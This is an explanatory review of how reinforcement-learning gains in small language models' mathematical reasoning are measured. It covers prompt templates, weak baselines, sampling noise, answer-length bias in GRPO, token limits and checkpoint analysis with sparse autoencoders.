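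Their experiment used 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the 15,200 prompts set up a valid inference, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore..." The other half set up a fallacy by replacing the second premise with "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds by naming the person mentioned only once and copying the words that had followed that name. This gives the right conclusion for the valid inference but a wrong one for the fallacy.

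The experiment recorded only what the models wrote, so it does not establish that they were using this copying rule. One-line completions are also very different from competition mathematics, where copying would rarely produce the right number. Even so, the argument is a reason to treat a base model's answer, right or wrong, as poor evidence of whether it has an ability. Chan and colleagues recommend studying instruction-tuned models instead, but that would do little to show what reinforcement learning did to a base model.

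### The same weights, from 0% to 69%

The fixed text around a question in a prompt is called a template. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two popular base models with different templates. The R1 template, from DeepSeek's report, describes an assistant that reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. The Qwen-Math template uses Qwen's chat markers and asks for a boxed answer. Liu and colleagues also tried the bare question, and compared all three with the older practice of showing the model four solved problems first. The models always chose the most probable next token and could write up to 3,000 tokens. These are the accuracies, in percentages:

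| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five tests | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four solved problems | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Bare question | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved none of the MATH-500 problems with the R1 template and 69% with no template. A group that started with the R1 template and trained the model to 69% could report a gain of 69 points, although the untrained model scores just as well with no template. Liu and colleagues describe such a mismatch between model and template as destroying an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

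The effect of removing the template depends on the model, though. Liu and colleagues had a language model judge whether responses answered the question or merely continued the text. Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every time, while Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's original training text included questions joined to their answers, which would make these "base" models partly question-answering models already.

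### Seven papers and their baselines

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that baseline scores that were too low had distorted some of the most widely shared results in the field. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* examines seven papers, most of which reported large gains from weak or unusual training signals. One paper used random and wrong rewards, and another used a single training problem. Three rewarded the model's confidence in its own answers, one rewarded agreement among its answers, and one trained the model without a program to check its answers.

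Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in these papers with scores for the same models from Qwen's releases or from the standardised tests in Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The starting scores were much lower in most of the papers. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in Qwen's releases or the standardised tests. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the low starting scores came from badly chosen temperatures (the setting for how randomly each token is picked), short output limits, unsuitable formats, or a lack of worked examples.

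The gain reported from training on a single problem depends heavily on the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a gain of 37.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain to 21.9 points. Liu and colleagues measured it at 61.8% when prompted with only the question, which would reduce the gain to 11.8 points. In a later version of their abstract, Wang and colleagues put the improvement beyond format correction at 8.6 points.

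*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on random and wrong rewards, initially reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 from correct rewards and 21.4 from random ones. Graphcore Research, in a summary also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes that the starting score of 49.4% may be about 15 points too low, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found 64.3%. The higher baseline would reduce the gains to 13.9 and 6.5 points, so, as Graphcore Research points out, it does not account for all of the improvement.

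The main weakness of the critique is that these subtractions combine scores from different set-ups. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, and a set-up that added 15 points to the starting model might also have raised the trained model's score. They acknowledge that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model's score without worked examples to a starting score with them, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training. That is a reasonable minimum, and the criticism shows that several of the papers had not met it, though not that their methods had no effect.

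In a follow-up paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues reported that their results held across several prompts. They also found that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, about the same as the 18.4 points that Liu and colleagues gained by removing the Qwen-Math template. Placeholder text contains no mathematics, so the default prompt must have been lowering the model's score.

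### How much a score moves by chance

Even with a good prompt, a score on a short test is imprecise. AIME has 30 questions a year. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each one correctly, the standard error of its score on a single run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 percentage points. About 95% of runs would fall between 14% and 46%. Two equally able models, each tested once, would differ by 8 points or more about half the time, and many published gains on AIME are no larger than that.

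Real questions vary in difficulty, which divides the uncertainty into two parts. Write $p_i$ for the chance that the model solves question $i$, and $\bar p$ for the average. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{mean}\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}_{\text{luck in the answers}} + \underbrace{\text{var}(p_i)}_{\text{luck in the questions}}$$

If a model never solves half of the questions on a 30-question test and solves each of the others 60% of the time, its average score is 30%. Random variation in its answers contributes a standard error of 6.3 points, and the choice of questions contributes 5.5. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from the answers to 2.0 points but doesn't change the error from the choice of questions. Giving the starting and trained models the same questions cancels some of that error when comparing them, but finding out whether a gain extends beyond those 30 questions requires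 testing on more.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this instability in nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, running each one 20 times with different seeds, the numbers that start the random sampling. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, a 40-question competition set. They describe the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but independent sampling on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 cannot produce one above 9.1, so the larger figures are probably ranges. Changing the temperature moved averaged scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to 8.

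Hardware also affected the scores. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even though each score was an average over several runs. Some of that variation is probably sampling noise, since five averages of ten runs would typically span around 4 points by chance. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score unchanged at 26.6% and lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

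### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested released models and their starting models with the same software and hardware. They ran AIME ten times and MATH-500 three times, chose the best sampling settings for each model, and used a template suited to it. A selection of their results, in percentages, shows the score before and after reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
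|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 | 84.9 → 84.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 51.7 → 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 → 10.7 | 64.3 → 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

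R1-Distill-1.5B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written solutions. Most attempts to improve it further with reinforcement learning produced no reliable gain. Open-RS3's developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, and Tu and colleagues measured 30.9% averaged over 32 runs. DeepScaleR was the one clear exception, gaining about 8 points on each AIME, more than three times the standard error from run-to-run noise.

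Gains from base models held up better. On MATH-500, the models in the table that started from Qwen base models gained between 13 and 22 points when tested in the same set-up before and after training. This is stronger evidence than Chandak and colleagues' comparison of published scores, and it shows that low baselines do not explain all of the gains. But most of these models did not clearly outperform the versions that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, though Open-Reasoner-Zero did on most of the tests.

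However, using one set-up for all models does not guarantee a fair baseline. When Liu and colleagues gave the models only the question, they measured scores higher than these starting scores by 10 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and about 5 for the 7-billion-parameter version. If those higher baselines are right, Oat-Zero's gains on MATH-500 fall to roughly 12 and 10 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B base model at only 3.3% on MATH-500, against 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. A difference that large probably reflects whether the base model answered in a usable form more than its mathematical ability.

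Gains can also differ between the two AIME years. The 7-billion-parameter Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 test and 0.1 on the 2025 test, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older tests. Contamination could produce the same pattern. Difficulty could too, since a model that starts below 9% may be able to learn to solve few of the remaining questions. However, Open-Reasoner-Zero gained about 16 points on both tests.

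### Training every model for the test

Changing prompts and settings may not be enough to make a base model approach a test the way a trained model does. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore briefly trained every model on the test before comparing them. Each model first trained with GRPO on one problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, an attempt earned reward if its answer matched the most common one among the model's 32 attempts at that question.

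Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reported scores averaging 27 points higher than the base model's. After Wang and Heckel trained them all in this way, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill model built on the same base kept its lead, so the procedure does not make all models score the same. Wang and Heckel suggest that this model had learned something from imitating a stronger model that practice on the test could not teach.

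A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern. The base model's MATH-500 score rose from a reported 0.6% to 40.5% when retested, while the score of its reinforcement-trained version, Oat-Zero-3B, fell from a reported 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap between them shrank from 49.4 points to under 6. A little of that change came from the trained model's lower score, which may reflect different test settings, since the earlier figures come from the original papers.

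Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task. But their procedure is itself reinforcement learning, with 300 steps on the test questions, so a base model that has gone through it is no longer the starting model. It might have learned the same things that models learn from the published methods. The result does show that a model can acquire those things with only one labelled problem and its own votes. Elicitation is also the more likely explanation, because voting rewards an answer only if the model already gives it more often than any other. The models did not merely memorise answers to the questions they practised on. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500, accuracy was almost the same on the other half.

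The voting stage can fail when a model starts with little ability at the task. On a set of clinical cases, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without the single labelled example ended up giving appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses. Because the reward was for agreeing with the majority, nearly every response earned it.

*Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) samples the starting model more often without changing its weights. It compares models trained by two public recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO, with their starting models on two sets of 300 mathematics questions. An answer counts as reachable if the model produces it at least once in 200 attempts. Ordinary accuracy rose by 1.7 to 14.7 points in the four comparisons, but the starting model could already reach the correct answer to every question that the trained models newly answered correctly.

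The net gains also include losses. In the comparison with the largest gain, the trained model answered 68 new questions but lost 24 that the base model had answered, for a net gain of 44 out of 300. The number of questions it could answer correctly at least once in 200 attempts fell by 40. A correct answer in 200 attempts may be a lucky guess, so this does not prove that the base model had a sound method for all 68 questions. But it does mean that ordinary accuracy can rise, even from a fair baseline, while the range of questions a model can solve shrinks.

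### What to hold fixed

Both models should be tested on the same version of the same questions, with the same extractor, token limit, number of attempts, hardware and software. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, reported with their spread. Tu and colleagues recommend at least three runs on any test, along with a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts. They also recommend reporting accuracy on the questions that both models tried to answer, so that a model doesn't seem more skilled just because it is more willing to answer.

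Testing both models with the same prompt and sampling settings can be unfair. The trained model has usually practised with one particular template, which is unfamiliar to the starting model. Tu and colleagues call for shared sampling settings, while Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best ones for each model. A shared prompt shows what training changed under one set of conditions, while choosing the best prompt for each model shows what training added beyond what a good prompt achieves alone.

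The second comparison is more informative for a claim about reasoning. It should include worked examples, although they are not a perfect control. Chan and colleagues point out that a model may copy the examples' surface pattern, and in Liu and colleagues' tests the Qwen models did worse with examples than with the question alone. An experimenter should therefore try several prompts, with and without examples, and give both models the same number of chances.

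The starting model's prompt has to be chosen on different questions from the ones used to score it. If ten equally good prompts were each tried once on AIME, with run-to-run noise of 6.3 points, the best one would score about 10 points above its true level by luck alone.

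## Does a longer answer mean more reasoning?

Even when both models get a good prompt and enough runs, a trained model often writes longer answers than its starting model. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Their view has some basis, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out more steps lets it do more computation before it gives an answer. But the training formula can lengthen answers whether or not the extra text helps. Accuracy can also rise simply because fewer answers hit the token limit before they reach a conclusion.

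### How the formula favours long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues, whose template tests appeared earlier, also found a length bias in GRPO. The goal of training is to raise the average reward, and standard theory gives the direction in which to shift the parameters. It is the average, over sampled answers, of

$$A \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $o$ is an answer of $|o|$ tokens to the question $q$, $A$ is its advantage, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The formula sums over tokens because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Every token has weight $A$, however long the answer is. GRPO divides the sum by the answer's length, which changes each token's weight to $A/|o|$.

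When half the answers in a group are correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. GRPO divides this by the number of tokens in the answer, so it penalises each token by 0.01 in a 100-token answer and by 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each choice in the short wrong answer, including the choice to stop, ten times as strongly as each choice in the long one. For correct answers the effect is reversed, because each token in a short answer gets a larger boost.

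The corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the token limit, so tokens in long and short wrong answers to the same question carry the same penalty. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which favours questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. (GRPO triples the rewards for a question that one answer in eight gets right, but only doubles them if four do.)

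Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's answers kept growing. The two methods reached similar accuracy on five mathematics tests, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. The late growth under GRPO therefore doesn't seem to have improved accuracy.

Several popular implementations of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, had the same bias. One of them was the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, where answer length and accuracy also rose together. Because of the shared bias, that result is weaker independent confirmation of DeepSeek's than its use of a different algorithm suggests.

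It is less clear how much of the growth the bias explains. Answers grew longer early on even with Dr. GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges the effect in GRPO to be minor, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. The common alternative is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this makes the balance between rewards and penalties depend on length. If a group's wrong answers are twice as long as its right ones, the wrong answers' tokens take up twice as large a share of the update.

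### Shorter answers from eight problems

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the increase in length to wrong answers in general. Their PPO reward is negative for a wrong answer, and a longer answer makes the loss smaller, so a training set full of unsolvable problems favours long answers. Some of the longer attempts happen to succeed, and training reinforces them. On this account, answers get longer first, and greater accuracy is sometimes a by-product of the extra length.

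The argument does not apply directly to GRPO, which assigns an advantage of zero when every answer in a group is wrong. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems it could not solve, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because the penalty for drift was the only training signal left. On problems that models solved 16% to 38% of the time, accuracy rose and answers became shorter with both algorithms.

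A second round of training, using PPO on only eight problems, shortened the answers of two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965 on MATH-500 and from 12,104 to 6,752 on AIME 2024. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems shrank by 37% to 45%.

Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, which is slightly generous. All six mathematics scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The average rose only because of gains of 12.5 and 7.4 points on multiple-choice science questions, and a reward for boxed answers could have produced some of those gains just by changing how the models formatted their answers. Still, these models could evidently drop about half of their text with little loss of accuracy.

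### Ten base models

The broadest evidence on length comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, in which Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with nearly the same recipe. Each model was trained on about 8,000 school and competition problems, chosen to suit its ability, and rewarded only for correct answers. Answers became longer in nine of the ten models, even though this version of GRPO did not divide each answer's loss by its length, so that division cannot be the only cause of growth.

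To see what the longer answers added, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for four behaviours in answers to olympiad problems: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach after finding an error), setting subgoals, and enumeration (working through cases). The table shows average percentage accuracy over six tests. Its last three models are larger than the small models discussed here.

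| Base model | Accuracy | Answer length | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | rose | subgoals up four- to fivefold, more verification |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | rose | subgoals up four- to fivefold, more verification |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | rose, often cut off | rare throughout |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | about 300 to over 1,200 tokens | verification and enumeration up three- to fourfold |
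| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | rose slowly | common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | no steady rise | no figure given |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | rose | verification and enumeration up three- to fourfold |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | rose | no figure given |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | rose | verification and backtracking from near 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | rose slowly | common from the start, little change |

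Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 22 points while the average length of its completed answers barely changed. The average across all answers fluctuated because the number cut off at the length limit changed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model's 4,000-token context left little room for longer answers and that the training problems were too easy to require them.

Answers can also grow longer without becoming more accurate. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on harder problems, its answers grew much longer but its accuracy did not improve. A high share of its answers were cut off at the length limit, and many of these were gibberish in a mixture of languages. In most of the models, the limit cut off fewer than 5% of answers, and completed answers grew longer. A reward that penalized answers outside a box had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B as the harder problems had on Mistral-7B.

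The behaviour counts record whether an answer contains a behaviour at least once, so longer answers have more chances to be counted. If every 300 tokens had a 10% chance of containing a check, a 300-token answer would contain one 10% of the time and a 1,200-token answer 34% of the time. The rise in DeepSeek-Math-7B is about that size, so it could reflect more text of the same kind. The evidence of new reasoning is stronger for Mistral-Small-24B, because quadrupling the length of answers that almost never contain a check would leave the share with a check far below 50%. Zeng and colleagues also found that the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model on competition problems when both had up to 128 tries, which they take as evidence of better reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers grew longer with little change in behaviour.

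### When an answer runs out of room

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting the limit for an untrained Qwen3-4B from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 truncated its answers to 93.3% of problems and lowered its score by 30.5 points. Two versions trained to write concisely scored 61.0% and 62.3% with about 2,000 tokens, which is about as well as the untrained model did with 8,000. Comparing the models only at the tighter limit would make training appear to add some 30 points.

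The token limit can also affect which of two trained models looks better. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Oat-Zero-1.5B averaged 42.1% with 3,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size averaged 22.0%. With 8,000 tokens, the distilled model reached 41.5%.

Truncated responses are easy to mistake for failures of the answer extractor. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the extractor found no answer in 9.8% of responses at a limit of 1,024 tokens, and nearly all of these were truncated. At a limit of 5,120 tokens, it found no answer in 3.3%. The set of problems that counted as too hard for the model barely changed, though, so truncation does not always distort the result a researcher cares about.

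Yang attributed most of the change at tight token limits to models finishing in time, and also tested the starting models at higher limits. Yang selected problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, then scored them on separate samples so that chance differences in the first samples would not inflate the gap. The starting models averaged 44% on these problems and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. On problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 38% to 59%, slightly below the trained models' 65%.

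A tight token limit can also put a trained model at a disadvantage. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B finished 98% of its answers, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained from it and learned to write longer answers, finished only 65%.

### The same limit can still mislead

Giving both models the same token limit sounds like a fair test, but the result can depend entirely on which limit the tester picks. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small models that already wrote long chains of thought, with limits too short for most of their answers to competition problems. They then compared each model with its starting model at a range of limits. These are the results, in percentages, for Qwen3.5-4B on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, after GRPO with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

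| Token limit in the test | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, accuracy | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Trained model, accuracy | 1.1 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Starting model, answers cut off | 100 | 100 | 95 | 67 | 33 | 7 |

(The accuracies average sixteen attempts per problem, while the truncation rates appear to come from one, so the rows do not match exactly.)

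A paper that tested only at 8,000 tokens would report that training raised the model's score by 41 points. At 64,000 tokens, the same training lowers the score by 22 points, because the trained model stops improving once it has twice the token limit used in training. All 18 main training runs, across the three models, showed the same reversal. The training limits were deliberately tight, and a looser limit might do less damage.

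The starting model may have scored low at short token limits because it had found the answer but kept writing. To test this, Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at the limit and prompted it for an answer. At 4,000 tokens, this added 56.2 points on a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, though some of that gain must come from lucky guesses. On AIME it added only 8.9 points, while a model trained with a 4,000-token limit led by 34.8. So most of the lead on AIME did not come from answers that the starting model had found but not stated. The trained model used fewer tokens to solve problems that the starting model could often solve with more.

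The researchers deleted the trained model's conclusion, added "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. Its AIME score at 64,000 tokens did not change, so its ceiling was not just the result of stopping early.

They traced the effect mainly to the zero reward for unfinished answers. When they prompted for an answer at the limit during training as well, the trained model scored within about 2 points of the starting model at both 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, so both the gain and the damage disappeared. Replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO made almost no difference: the model scored 48.4% at 8,000 tokens and 55.6% at 64,000. In this experiment, the token limit affected the model's answers far more than the length bias did, but each variation used a single training run.

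### When the extra tokens do real work

The starting model's results in that table are also some of the best evidence that length can matter. Its AIME score rose from 9% to 79% as the token limit increased from 8,000 to 64,000. Interrupting it early on AIME recovered few correct answers, so it was probably still working on most of the problems it would later solve.

For some tasks, there are theoretical reasons to expect longer answers to reflect more reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens a model needs. On tasks such as finding the majority value in a list, this number grows at least in proportion to the size of the problem. Tests on two large commercial models were consistent with this. GPT-5.2's accuracy was almost perfect when it could reason but fell towards chance when it could not, and the number of reasoning tokens it used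 grew in line with problem size. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it needed no reasoning and did not write more as the lists grew.

Training that cuts reasoning short hurts performance on examples where the model previously reasoned at length. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens gained 2.5 points on examples where it had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but lost 5.9 points where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095.

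Longer answers are not always more accurate, though. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, repeatedly trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

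Across many sampled answers to each problem, longer reasoning made the model's most common answer correct more often. It also scattered the individual answers more widely around that answer, so any one attempt became less dependable. Ordinary accuracy can therefore completely hide the improvement in the most common answer.

The useful length also depends on how hard the problem is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), whose tests include a 32-billion-parameter model, found that the best token limit on MATH-500 ranged from about 1,000 for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

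These results are good evidence that extra tokens can help a model, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning taught a model to use them, since Qwen3.5-4B made better use of a long answer before this training than after it.

### Separating length from ability

Researchers should compare the models at several token limits, including the one used in training and one high enough for nearly every answer from both models to finish. If an accuracy gain disappears at the high limit, it came mostly from more answers finishing within the lower limit. Researchers should also report the share of answers cut off at each limit alongside accuracy, because the average length of completed answers excludes the longest attempts and can look stable even as more answers are cut off.

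The lengths of right and wrong answers also need to be measured separately. If wrong answers grow while right ones stay the same, the training formula is a likely cause. Liu and colleagues measured both for R1-Zero, a much larger model, and its base model. On average, correct answers grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. The length bias favours short correct answers, so it cannot explain the whole increase. Wrong answers were longer both before and after training, but this may be because harder questions tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty.

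Some gains remain after these controls. Yang tested models on competition mathematics, using the length limit from each trained model's training, and compared accuracy only on problems that both the starting and trained models finished. Where the starting models finished at least 90% of their answers, better accuracy on finished answers added 8.1 points on average, and changes in how often models finished subtracted 1.1. Neither truncation nor extra room to write explains the 8.1-point gain.

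## What changes between early and late checkpoints?

Part of a gain can remain after an experimenter has fixed the extractor, the baseline and the token limit. Comparing the starting and finished models doesn't show how that part arose, because it combines everything that changed in between. Testing checkpoints saved during training can separate changes that happen at different times. For example, suppose a model learns to tag its answers in the first 50 steps and gets better at arithmetic over the next 2,000. Comparing the starting and finished models shows one large gain, but the checkpoints show a quick early gain in tagging and a slower gain in arithmetic.

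### Separate curves for format, accuracy and length

The experimenter gives every checkpoint the same questions in the same prompt, with the same token limit and the same rule for choosing tokens. The questions should come from outside the training set. The experimenter should plot separate curves for the share of well-formed answers, lenient accuracy, and average length, along with the share of answers that hit the token limit. Strict accuracy can rise steeply just because more answers are in the right format. Lyu points out that Xiaomi's developers saw something similar in their model MiMo, which mainly adapted to the answer extractor during the first steps of reinforcement learning.

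Intermediate checkpoints can also show a gain that the final one has partly lost. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Its score on competition problems rose from 56% to about 67% within 200 steps, then fell part of the way back. Its AIME score rose from 13.3% to about 20% over the same period, a gain of only two questions out of 30. As with prompts, an experimenter who wants to report the best checkpoint has to choose it using questions separate from those used for the reported score.

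### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Curves like these show when a model's answers change, but not what changes inside the model. Du, Tang and colleagues tracked both in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it with GRPO for 600 steps and compared 13 checkpoints, taken every 50 steps starting at step 0. The model earned the reward only if it put the correct number inside answer tags or a box.

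At every layer and every token, a language model computes an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use. In this model the list has 1,536 numbers. Few of them mean anything alone, because the model represents far more than 1,536 things as overlapping patterns across the list. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. It learns a dictionary of them, called features, and rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of just a few:

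$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first matrix gives each of 12,288 features a score for how strongly it is present. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second matrix rebuilds the activation from those 32 features, and training makes the result $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the original. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the tokens on which it is strongest.

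Two autoencoders trained separately number their features differently, so feature 500 at one checkpoint has nothing to do with feature 500 at another. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from all 13 checkpoints together and then froze it. The drift of a feature $f$ is the change in its average strength $\bar{a}_f$ between the starting model and the last checkpoint $T$:

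$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

The activations rebuilt from this dictionary miss about 52% of the variation in the originals, and anything in the missing half could change without showing up as drift. Du and colleagues also measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of GRPO on a logic task, took its measurements at the same point and lists this as a limitation, because they would miss a circuit that forms only while the model writes out its reasoning.

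### Formatting first

Only about ten features drifted substantially, and the largest drift near the output was more than four times the largest in the early layers. The features that grew stronger fired on arithmetic operators, the edges of typeset formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that weakened fired on connecting phrases and on the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

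A shrinking learning rate alone would not produce such an early change. On a cosine schedule over 600 steps, the first 50 steps account for only about 17% of the summed learning rate. Du and colleagues call the drift gradual, which is hard to reconcile with the 86%. The checkpoints were 50 steps apart and most of the change fell between the first two, so the experiment could not show whether it was sudden.

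Calling these features "formatting" is partly an interpretation, because a model that starts to write out its working in more steps will also produce more operators and step breaks. Park and colleagues cite a warning that such features may track the wording of a chain of thought rather than the computation behind it.

The accuracy scores support the formatting interpretation more directly. These are the results, in percentages, with the longer run measured against its own baseline:

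| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Well-formed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After the short run | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Starting model, measured again | 5.0 | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8 | 40.8 | 98.3 |

Strict accuracy more than tripled in the short run, while lenient accuracy rose by 3.3 points. In one GSM8K example, the starting model worked out that the answer was 7 but left off the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tags.

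Du and colleagues traced the apparent plateau at the end of the short run to the shrinking learning rate. When they resumed training from that point with a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. By then every correct answer was also well-formed, so better formatting could not add any further gain. They conclude that short training mostly teaches the model a format, and that longer training can modestly improve its reasoning.

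### What 120 questions can show

The widths of the study's confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 questions. If that was the test size, the short run raised the number of strictly correct answers from 6 to 21, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance. Leniently correct answers rose only from 33 to 37. The 95% intervals for lenient accuracy mostly overlap, running from 20% to 36% before training and from 23% to 40% after it. A paired comparison is more sensitive because both models answered the same questions, but it wouldn't rule out chance either. Even if the trained model gained four correct answers and lost none, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

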